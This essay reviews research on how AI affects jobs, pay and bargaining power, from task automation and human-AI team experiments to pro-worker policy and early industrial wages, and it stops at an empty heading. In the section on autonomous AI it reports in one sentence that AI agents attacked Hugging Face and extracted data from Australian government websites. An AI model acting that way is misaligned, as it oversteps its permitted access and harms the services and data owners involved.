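In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He argued that the remaining tenth could grow to fill the day while workers became far more productive. He sounded more hopeful than in his earlier warnings about office jobs. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there might instead be less work to do, and so fewer workers.

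Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work on every legal case and the rest takes as long as before. Each lawyer can then handle ten times as many cases, so the firm needs all its lawyers only if it gets ten times as many cases. If clients want better advice and lawyers spend three times as long on the remaining work, the firm still needs more than three times as many cases to keep them all busy. If clients want neither more cases nor better advice, nine out of ten lawyers have nothing to do, even though AI can't do the last tenth.

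The condition is much easier to meet when AI does less of the job. If reading scans takes 36 percent of radiologists' time and AI did all of it, each radiologist could handle 56 percent more patients. Demand for scans grew by about that much between 2000 and 2008. But if reading takes 60 percent of their time, each could handle 150 percent more patients, and demand would have to grow by 150 percent to keep them all busy.

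Firms can also change who does the remaining work. A law firm might keep its partners and have them use AI for the document review that junior lawyers used to do. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that keeping a top job's tasks together can eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In the law firm, the juniors would lose their jobs partly because the partners' tasks are kept together.

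Average pay in the remaining jobs may not show how many jobs and how much income workers have lost. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over almost every task. In this model, average pay in the jobs people still do can hold steady or even rise while the number of those jobs and total income from work fall towards zero.

### What exposure scores leave out

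Many forecasts about AI and jobs start from exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could perform or speed up. According to Imas, a widely cited 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of about 19 percent. The paper counts a task as directly exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so a person may still do an exposed task, only faster.

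People often read these scores as forecasts of job losses. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations he had made with a language model over a weekend. It spread quickly as a list of doomed jobs, although Karpathy said it was a rough measure of how digital each job was.

Most exposure scores add up tasks as if they were independent. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that this overstates job losses when the tasks depend on one another. It can also understate them, because a truck driver may get a low score until a machine can drive. A score that counts only how many tasks AI could do doesn't distinguish between a job that loses its easy tasks and one that loses its hard ones. Gans still thinks exposure is a useful guide to where AI might matter, but would combine it with data on how workers spend the time they save and how firms redesign jobs.

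The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), knows of no specific task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists keeps growing. Narayanan takes this as a sign that a list of tasks may not fully describe a job. The law explains part of the puzzle, but the same thing happens in the three-task example, which involves no law. Machines in that example can do every task at least as well as the person did alone, so the job is 100 percent exposed in every row of the table, whether the person adds 2, 4 or nothing.

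## What people and AI achieve together in experiments

In the three-task example, machines of quality 1 made the person more valuable and machines of quality 3 made the person unnecessary, although output rose in both cases. Both would look like successes in an experiment that only compares people with AI to people without it.

"Human-AI complementarity" can mean three things. People may do better with AI than without it. A person and an AI together may do better than either alone, which researchers call synergy. Or AI may raise the person's marginal product, the result that matters most for wages.

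Suppose an office has to answer 100 questions a day and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Here are three invented cases:

| Right answers: person alone | AI alone | Both together | What the person adds to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| 60 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 90 | 70 |

AI helps the person in every row. In the top row, though, the office would get more right answers from the AI alone. The middle row shows synergy, but the person now adds 10 right answers instead of 60. The person is worth more to the office than before only in the bottom row, where the AI is of little use without somebody to guide it.

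Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, show how a useful tool can make effort less valuable. In one of their models, a doctor must decide which of two diseases a patient has. More effort makes the diagnosis more accurate, but with diminishing returns, and AI gives the doctor a head start. Suppose that guessing is right 50 percent of the time, an hour of work raises this to 75 percent, and a second hour raises it to 83 percent. If AI does the equivalent of the first hour, the doctor's hour adds 8 percentage points instead of 25. But knowing how to treat the disease usually becomes more valuable, because more of the diagnoses are right.

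### Customer support

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, their employer, a large software company, introduced an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got access in different months. The study could therefore compare how output changed for agents who had just received the assistant and for those still without it.

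With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. The gain was about 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

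The assistant's developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents, so it probably spread those agents' methods to everyone else. When a software fault made the assistant unavailable, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they first got it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

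The study shows that AI helped people, but it did not test the assistant alone, so it cannot show whether people and AI together did better than AI alone. It is also unclear how the assistant affects the value of experienced agents. If a newcomer can learn in two months what used to take six, experience becomes less scarce, much as it did for inventory clerks when computers took over their harder tasks.

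### Product teams, doctors and programmers

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble shows how AI can change the value of working with a colleague. In mid-2024, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues had 791 of the company's professionals spend a day developing ideas for real products (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2026). They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing which group had written them.

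| | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +6.3% | 9.5% |
| One person with GPT-4 | +9.6% | 7.7% |
| Two people with GPT-4 | +10.2% | 15.0% |

A second person raised the average quality of proposals by about 6 percent without AI but made almost no difference with it, so GPT-4 largely substituted for a colleague. But a second person raised the chance of a top proposal more with AI (about 7 percentage points) than without it (about 4), although these estimates are imprecise.

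Nobody scored proposals written by GPT-4 alone. This is a serious gap because AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the final proposals. People with AI were worse at judging their own ideas. They picked the best of their five ideas about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases using their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, and so also did much better than the doctors who could consult it. But written cases favour AI, because somebody has already examined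 the patient and written down the relevant facts.

Beginners can gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. But students could get a gain like this by copying the model's answer.

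The first careful trial with experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) studied 16 developers doing 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

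METR (2026) then repeated the trial with tools from late 2025, including agents that can carry out a whole programming task. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4 percent less. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks where they expected it to help most. One avoided tasks that AI could do in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

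Agents still don't help everyone. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an industry study of robotics developers, found that most results were worse with AI than without it, partly because the developers had little experience with agents. Only one task, which involved very repetitive code, went at least as well with AI as without it on both days of the study.

### Comparing pairs with the better partner

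By 2023 there were enough experiments to study how often synergy occurs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older ones that sort things into categories, such as real and fake reviews. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much results vary within an experiment. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

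| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

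AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is more reliable.

Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find new experiments on generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 it included 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The earlier estimate of this loss was 0.23, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that the loss has grown.

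The figure of 0.35 also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which lag behind the technology. The Procter & Gamble experiment, for example, took place in mid-2024 but wasn't published until June 2026, when GPT-4 was long out of date.

Some recent studies do find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing recommendations from a language model. They did about 10 percent better than the model alone or people without the model, whichever was stronger.

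*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5 percent right. They then worked with either GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that scored 71 percent alone, or Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that scored 39 percent alone. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 points and Llama by about 16, so both pairings did better than either partner alone.

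The people also improved on what each model did alone. With Llama, the pair got roughly 72 percent right, about 32 points more than Llama alone. With GPT-4o, the pair got roughly 80 percent right, only 8 or 9 points more than GPT-4o alone. The better model helped people more but gained less from their help. This is only one comparison between two models, both far behind those of late 2026, but Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses are consistent with this result. In the newer analysis, AI gives people a larger boost when it is the stronger partner. In the older one, the pair does worse than the AI alone in those same cases. The productivity gain from AI can therefore grow even as the person's contribution shrinks.

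### When a person can improve on the AI

To improve on the AI, a person has to be right about something the AI gets wrong, and the pair has to use the person's answer. To see how hard this is with true-or-false questions, suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time and the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements per 100 questions | AI is right in | Person is right in | Share of disagreements the person must settle correctly to match the AI |
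|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| 80% | 44 | 32 | 12 | 73% |
| 95% | 41 | 38 | 3 | 93% |

When the AI is 80 percent accurate, the person can add at most 12 right answers per hundred. Somebody who settles only 70 percent of the disagreements correctly makes the result slightly worse. At 95 percent accuracy, a person can add at most 3, and almost anyone who regularly overrules the AI will make the result worse.

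Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and AI together did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. In identifying birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, the AI again 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. They suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI can also tell when to trust it.

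The fact that people and AI make different mistakes is of little use if nobody can tell which of them is right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes a test with 717 items in which people were right 46.1 percent of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 53.4 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 70.4 percent of the time, because people knew many answers that the model missed. But even the best method of choosing between human and AI answers was right 53.4 percent of the time, no better than the model alone.

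The table assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. A person with information the AI lacks can do much better than the table shows. When patients tell a doctor that they have stopped taking their medicine, the doctor may be right in exactly the cases where the AI is wrong, and a better model won't change that. But if the doctor types this into the system, the AI has it too. The doctor's advantage then comes from finding out the fact, which takes skill with patients but perhaps not skill in diagnosis.

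People can also learn when to defer to the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the first meta-analysis and found that explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when people also learned whether their answers were right, and with losses when they did not. Some people may also be better at working with AI than others. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were good at working out what information the AI had benefited more from using it, even though they were no better at solving the problems alone.

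### Over-reliance and the cost of checking

People who trust AI too much adopt its mistakes. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with an explanation but could not discuss it with the AI. On every question where the AI was wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. In the group that could talk with the AI, people switched from a wrong answer to a right one much more often than the reverse, which suggests that being able to ask questions helps.

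Careful checking prevents such mistakes, but it takes time. Suppose that writing a report takes an hour without AI. AI can draft it instantly, but checking the draft takes 45 minutes, and one draft in five needs another 30 minutes of repairs. The average report then takes 51 minutes, 9 fewer than without AI. If checking takes 55 minutes instead, the average rises to 61 minutes, and it is quicker not to use AI.

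Better models make each check less useful. Finding one mistake takes nearly 4 hours of checking when one draft in five has a mistake, and more than 37 hours when one in fifty does. That may still be worthwhile for a bridge design or a cancer diagnosis, but for most reports it would make sense to stop checking. Checking jobs are therefore safest where rare mistakes do serious harm.

The work of checking can also fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. By May 2026 the data covered 22,000 developers. Individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. The data are not experimental, so AI may not have caused all of the increase. But a trial that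 times only the person writing the code would miss this extra work.

The cost of making AI more accurate may keep people involved for longer. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue that it is often cheap to make AI fairly good at a task but very expensive to make it nearly perfect, so firms save money by leaving the rest to people. They estimate that a typical firm would find it worthwhile to automate about 11 percent of the labour, measured by pay, in tasks that computer vision could do. Far more automation is worthwhile when many firms share an AI service and its development cost, which is how language models are mostly sold. When firms adopt AI this way, it usually does all but a small part of the task.

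### From productivity to pay

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not show what happens to wages or jobs, because it compares workers while the employer keeps the job, the number of staff and the price of the service much the same. The larger effects come later, when firms change these things and their competitors respond. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their data do not show wages, overall labour demand or the skills of the people the company hired.

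Higher productivity in customer support could help or hurt agents. If customers have no more problems than before, agents who solve 15 percent more per hour can do the same work in 13 percent fewer hours. Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay, so some agents may have earned more at first. But the company could later raise the targets, or offer a lower basic wage because newcomers now learn the job faster.

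Based on its results, Procter & Gamble could have people work alone with AI and get nearly the same average quality from half as many people. But if it cares most about finding a few outstanding products, it has a reason to keep people in pairs and give every pair AI.

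## Whether AI can be steered to complement workers

Procter & Gamble can choose how its staff use AI, but it is limited to the tools that exist. Several economists think that developers build too many tools that replace people and too few that make people more valuable, and that governments should change this.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, made an early case for AI that complements workers. A machine passes Alan Turing's test if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argued that this is a poor goal for AI because a machine that imitates workers can replace them, and they then lose the power to demand a share of the gains. They may also lose the political power they need to improve their position, which is why he calls it a trap. If machines instead do things that people cannot, employers still need workers, who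 can still bargain.

Brynjolfsson also expected augmentation to create more wealth than automation. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, such as making clay pots and weaving tunics, the Greeks would have had plenty of free time but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from new products.

Brynjolfsson returned to the subject in an essay for *Navigating the Future of Work* (Brynjolfsson, Thierer and Acemoglu, 2024), and later became known for tracking possible job losses from AI in payroll data. Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu is pleased that Brynjolfsson increasingly calls for AI that complements people, which Acemoglu calls "my bugbear for almost two decades". Acemoglu's own position is stricter, because he does not consider all augmentation good for workers.

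### Five types of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Pay depends partly on how scarce the expertise is, as it does in new kinds of job. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a guard within three days.

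The paper sorts technologies by what they do to expertise and to the labour share:

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their usual tasks better | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating: machines take over tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
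| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down |
| New-task-creating: work appears that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic cabling | Up | Up |

Acemoglu and colleagues call only technologies that create new tasks "unambiguously pro-worker". Better tools for old tasks, such as a lighter hammer for carpenters, can reduce workers' pay. New tasks add to the work people do, and since nobody was doing them before, no existing expert faces new competition.

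Three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the differences. American mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024, and they need specific training to be certified. The first tool uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for expertise, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The job would, however, open up to people who now earn less elsewhere. The second tool suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics and fills in their paperwork. Mechanics could take on harder problems, but novices would also learn faster and compete with experienced colleagues.

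The third tool teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so almost nobody would lose from it. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that such cases are unusual, and that today's trainees may resent the next group of newcomers.

Even new tasks can leave some workers worse off, because new products replace old ones. Cars created work for mechanics but took it from grooms and carriage makers. New tasks may also pay badly. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but these jobs were quick to learn and paid little.

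Some tools already in use are harder to classify as pro-worker or labour-saving. Patent examiners must check whether an invention is new, and a single search could take a full day and cover thousands of documents. In 2021 the US patent office began adding AI to its search software. One tool, More Like This, finds documents similar to one the examiner has marked as relevant, even if they use different words. It takes seconds, where the old search tool took hours. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker because examiners may now be able to make deeper comparisons. If examiners only do the same work faster, it may just save labour.

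A chatbot for food-delivery couriers in China has clearer results. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a building, so those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot that turns these couriers' typed messages into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and hearing-impaired couriers then outperformed the others, in line with their greater experience.

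### Why the market might build the wrong tools

Firms should want tools that make their staff more productive, so Acemoglu and colleagues have to explain why firms would buy too few of them. Their best argument concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns 40 dollars an hour but would produce and earn only 25 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for 35. The firm saves 5 dollars an hour by buying the machine, but the worker loses 15. The economy has spent 35 dollars to free someone who now produces 25, so total output falls by 10 dollars. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such well-paid tasks. Managers in conflict with a union also have reason to prefer machines that make them less dependent on its members.

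The developers' reasons are harder to test. Large AI companies already know how to sell automation software, and start-ups tend to build what those companies might buy. Many researchers also see AGI as the highest goal of their field.

Acemoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely partly on anecdotes. They also sound more confident in the abstract of the Brookings paper, where these market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI", than in the abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), where the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

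The paper has nine policy proposals, which work in different ways:

| How the policy is meant to work | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Government pays for or chooses better tools | Guide AI in health care and education; hire AI experts; fund research; offer prizes |
| Other tools become more profitable | Tax labour and software more equally; enforce competition law |
| Workers gain more control | Give workers a say in how firms use AI; protect their expertise from unpaid use as training data |
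| More people may do skilled work | Loosen licensing rules, so that nurses with AI can do more of what doctors do |

Taxes can lead a firm to replace a worker with software that costs more before tax. Suppose a worker costs 90 dollars before tax and software that does the same job costs 100. If taxes add 30 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to the cost of the software, the firm pays 117 dollars for the worker or 105 for the software, so it chooses the software even though the software uses more resources. With a 15 percent tax on both, the worker costs 103.50 dollars and the software 115, so the firm keeps the worker.

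### Can AI work alone?

Acemoglu and colleagues base much of their optimism on a prediction that, in most cases, "AI will prove more effective at collaboration than at automation". They reason that a machine must be nearly flawless to work alone but can still be useful as a collaborator if it makes mistakes. As a warning, they cite an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish.

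By late 2026 this prediction looked too pessimistic about autonomous AI, at least in programming. Agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still made mistakes, but they didn't have to be nearly flawless, because a computer can test a program automatically and the agent can try again. If each attempt has a 70 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, and the tests catch every mistake, the agent completes about 97 percent of tasks within three attempts.

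When the savings are large enough, firms also automate work that machines do worse than people. Automated customer service, Acemoglu's own example of a "so-so technology", contradicts the idea that automation has to be almost perfect.

Taking people out of a task is harder when mistakes are dangerous or difficult to detect, and more capable AI agents can do more damage. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Joshua Gans mentions agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and extracted data from Australian government websites. Acemoglu suspects that training AI to meet imperfect targets makes it brittle, and he would limit AI to safe uses. Gans objects that this would prevent the experiments through which people learn what AI is good for.

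Still, people do not necessarily work well with an unreliable AI. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this analysis and propose public funding for research on better designs.

In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese, Acemoglu predicts that AI will be able to fully replace people in less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He compares AI to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a speech-recognition program that was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers gained little from it for two decades because of company takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. The comparison is a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly, but it does not show that AI is better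 suited to collaborating with workers than to replacing them, because the same obstacles can delay a tool that helps workers.

### Is there such a thing as pro-worker AI?

Gans thinks the definition contradicts itself, because a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes their expertise less scarce and so less valuable. Education has the same effect. Mass schooling ended the large advantage that literate people had when few could read and write, but people don't generally conclude that schools are bad for workers.

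Suppose 100 mechanics earn 40 dollars an hour, and a new tool lets 100 people who earned 20 dollars do the same job. If they all end up earning 32 dollars, each original mechanic loses 8 dollars an hour and each newcomer gains 12. Total pay rises from 6,000 to 6,400 dollars an hour, although the original mechanics' expertise is worth less. Acemoglu and colleagues call such tools ambiguous rather than harmful, but the value of existing expertise is a poor measure of how workers do as a group.

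Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which tools will help workers. An assistant that identifies what each pupil finds difficult might make schools want more teachers, or it might let people with less training teach. He sees no obvious link between most of the nine policies and a specific market failure. This criticism seems fair for hiring AI experts, though hiring them could still be sensible. It seems less fair for taxes, because the distortion and the remedy are easy to identify.

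*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (ITIF, 2026), an essay from a technology-policy think tank, argues that much of the growth in living standards comes from doing old tasks with less labour, as farmers did with tractors. It also cites official US figures on workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent were working again, and most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before.

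Even if everyone who found work had a full-time job and 60 percent of them matched their old pay, only about 40 percent of all the displaced workers would have matched it, although some of the others may have retired by choice. Acemoglu and colleagues also write that automation can raise wages and that efficiency is worth having, though the essay treats them as opponents of automation.

Tadepalli objects that only half of the definition describes a technology. A tool can expand what workers are able to do, but demand determines whether their expertise becomes more valuable, as with fertilizer. The iPhone fits the definition too, yet it reduced the need for bank tellers. The effect of More Like This also depends on whether the patent office uses the time saved to employ fewer examiners. A committee awarding research grants could not know this in advance.

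Two examples in the original paper support Tadepalli. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, guides them through their tasks and checks the finished work by camera. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues approve of the cleaners' assistant but not the Flex app, though they guess that the technology is much the same and that the two differ in intention. They also can't rule out that employers will find the cleaners' assistant more profitable as a tool for surveillance.

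Tadepalli considers the policies that change firms' incentives coherent, but sees them as redistribution and would rather discuss them openly as such. Tax reform does more than redistribute, though. In the example above, equal taxes stop a firm from choosing the more wasteful option, which makes the economy richer as well as helping the worker. Nobody has to certify the software as good or bad. But the reform only matters when the costs are close. If the software cost 60 dollars instead of 100, the firm would choose it under either tax system. As AI gets cheaper, equal taxes will save fewer jobs.

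Governments can probably do more to steer AI where they also decide how many people to employ. Public money makes up 92 percent of spending on American schools through high school. A school district can buy software that helps teachers and keep them all employed, while a private firm that buys a tool to help its workers can still cut staff.

Acemoglu admits that redirecting technology would be difficult. If neither incentives nor public purchasing protects workers' incomes, governments would have to redistribute money. One respondent to Acemoglu in Boston Review asks whether redistribution could work if 15 or 20 percent of people were without work. That would be much easier to fund than redistribution to most of the population, because most people would still be earning and paying taxes.

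### Bargaining power

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), economists at the Economic Policy Institute think tank, would leave the design of AI mostly alone. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they blame weak wage growth since 1979 on weaker unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. They reject the assumption that competition sets a single wage for each job. Changing jobs can mean a new commute, childcare arrangement and health insurance plan, so employers can often pay workers less than the value of their work without losing them.

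Bivens and Zipperer give the example of the electronic "black box" in long-distance lorries. Companies first used it to check that drivers took the rest breaks required for safety. Now it also helps companies avoid paying drivers for time when the lorry is not moving. The same box could prove that a driver had waited for hours at a port and deserved to be paid for it. Bivens and Zipperer argue that drivers don't get this money because they lack the power to demand it.

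Their broader evidence is that faster technological progress has not usually coincided with worse times for workers. In the late 1990s, the internet spread and productivity growth rose sharply, but unemployment was low and most workers' wages grew well. Across American business cycles since the Second World War, faster productivity growth has coincided with lower unemployment. Movement between occupations has also slowed, from about 13 percent of employment in the 1940s to 6 percent in the 2000s. Since 2000, Americans with a high school education but no degree have become much less likely to have a job. This has not happened to people with similar education in other rich countries, which had access to the same technology.

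The comparison between countries is good evidence that policy matters. The productivity figures are weaker evidence that technology is harmless, because productivity growth does not measure automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that displacement was faster after 1987 than before, even though productivity grew more slowly. Measures of job change also miss workers who keep the same occupation at lower pay. Acemoglu and colleagues note that inequality rose and labour shares fell in much of the industrialised world, so American policy cannot be the whole explanation.

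In May 2026, Bivens and Zipperer still described their level of alarm about AI as "pretty low" (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). They want stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment whatever happens with AI, but they accept that if AI did destroy the value of labour, governments would have to redistribute ownership.

The strongest reply, which Brynjolfsson made in 2022, is that bargaining power itself depends on technology. Suppose a worker produces 50 dollars' worth an hour and could earn 25 elsewhere. Any wage between 25 and 50 dollars is better for both the worker and the firm than parting, and a strong union might get 45. If a machine can do the job equally well for 30 dollars an hour, the firm has no reason to pay more than that unless the union can keep the machine out. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI, but workers are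 less likely to win such limits if a non-union competitor can use the machine and charge less.

A tool that raised the same worker's output to 70 dollars an hour would have the opposite effect. The worker and the firm could then agree on any wage between 25 and 70 dollars an hour, and a strong union would be worth more than before.

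## How workers fared in past waves of automation

Britain's handloom weavers lost most of their bargaining power in the early nineteenth century, when factories began to weave cotton cloth by machine. Pessimists about automation cite the weavers as a warning, while optimists point to the much richer economy that followed. Both have a point, because the number of jobs, the average wage and the careers of the people whose work machines took over can change in different directions and at very different speeds.

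### The Engels' pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage rose by only 12 percent (Allen 2009, *Engels' pause*). Allen named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described in 1845 how industrialists grew rich while their workers stayed poor. Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 was 65 by the time wages began to keep up with output. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

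In Allen's explanation, the new machines first made capital more valuable. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth, and profits took a growing share of national income. Owners saved part of their profits and built more factories and machines. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose with output. The task model gives a similar result if machines are scarce at first and plentiful later.

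Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive by restricting imports of grain. Allen suspects that these were incidental, because the model reproduces the slow wage growth without them. This isn't a strong argument, because Allen had too little data to estimate the model's main relationships and so chose values that made the model fit.

The figures are also in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real earnings. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent and workers' real earnings by 27 percent. By 1860 they had risen by 64 and 55 percent since 1770, so earnings had nearly caught up.

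Some estimates of wage growth are higher still. Gregory Clark's series shows real earnings rising by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf shows 35 percent. Clark concludes that workers, not capitalists, gained the most. Allen replies that Clark's price index is worse than the older one in some respects, and that even Clark's series shows wages not rising for part of the period. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series.

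The largest disagreement is about the labour share:

| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

Allen and Crafts start from the same money wages but adjust them for different prices. Suppose a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth falls by a fifth. The weaver can still buy only the same amount of bread, but the employer has to sell 25 percent more cloth to pay the wage. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of things workers bought, such as food. Crafts adjusted them for the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton goods, which were getting cheaper and were largely exported. Crafts's method is the right one for measuring the labour share, but Allen did not have the data for it. On Crafts's figures, profits grew mainly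 at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22 percent of national income in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

Crafts therefore sees the period mainly as one of slow growth. Before 1830, output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 percent a year, and steam power added almost nothing to that growth. The population was also growing so fast that, if earlier patterns had held, real wages would have been about 25 percent lower by 1820. Instead they rose slightly.

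This weakens the comparison between Engels' pause and a technology that raises productivity quickly. But workers gained little even though labour's share of income was stable. By Crafts's own estimate, 50 years of industrialisation raised what an average worker could buy by less than 12 percent, and some people did far worse than the average.

### The handloom weavers

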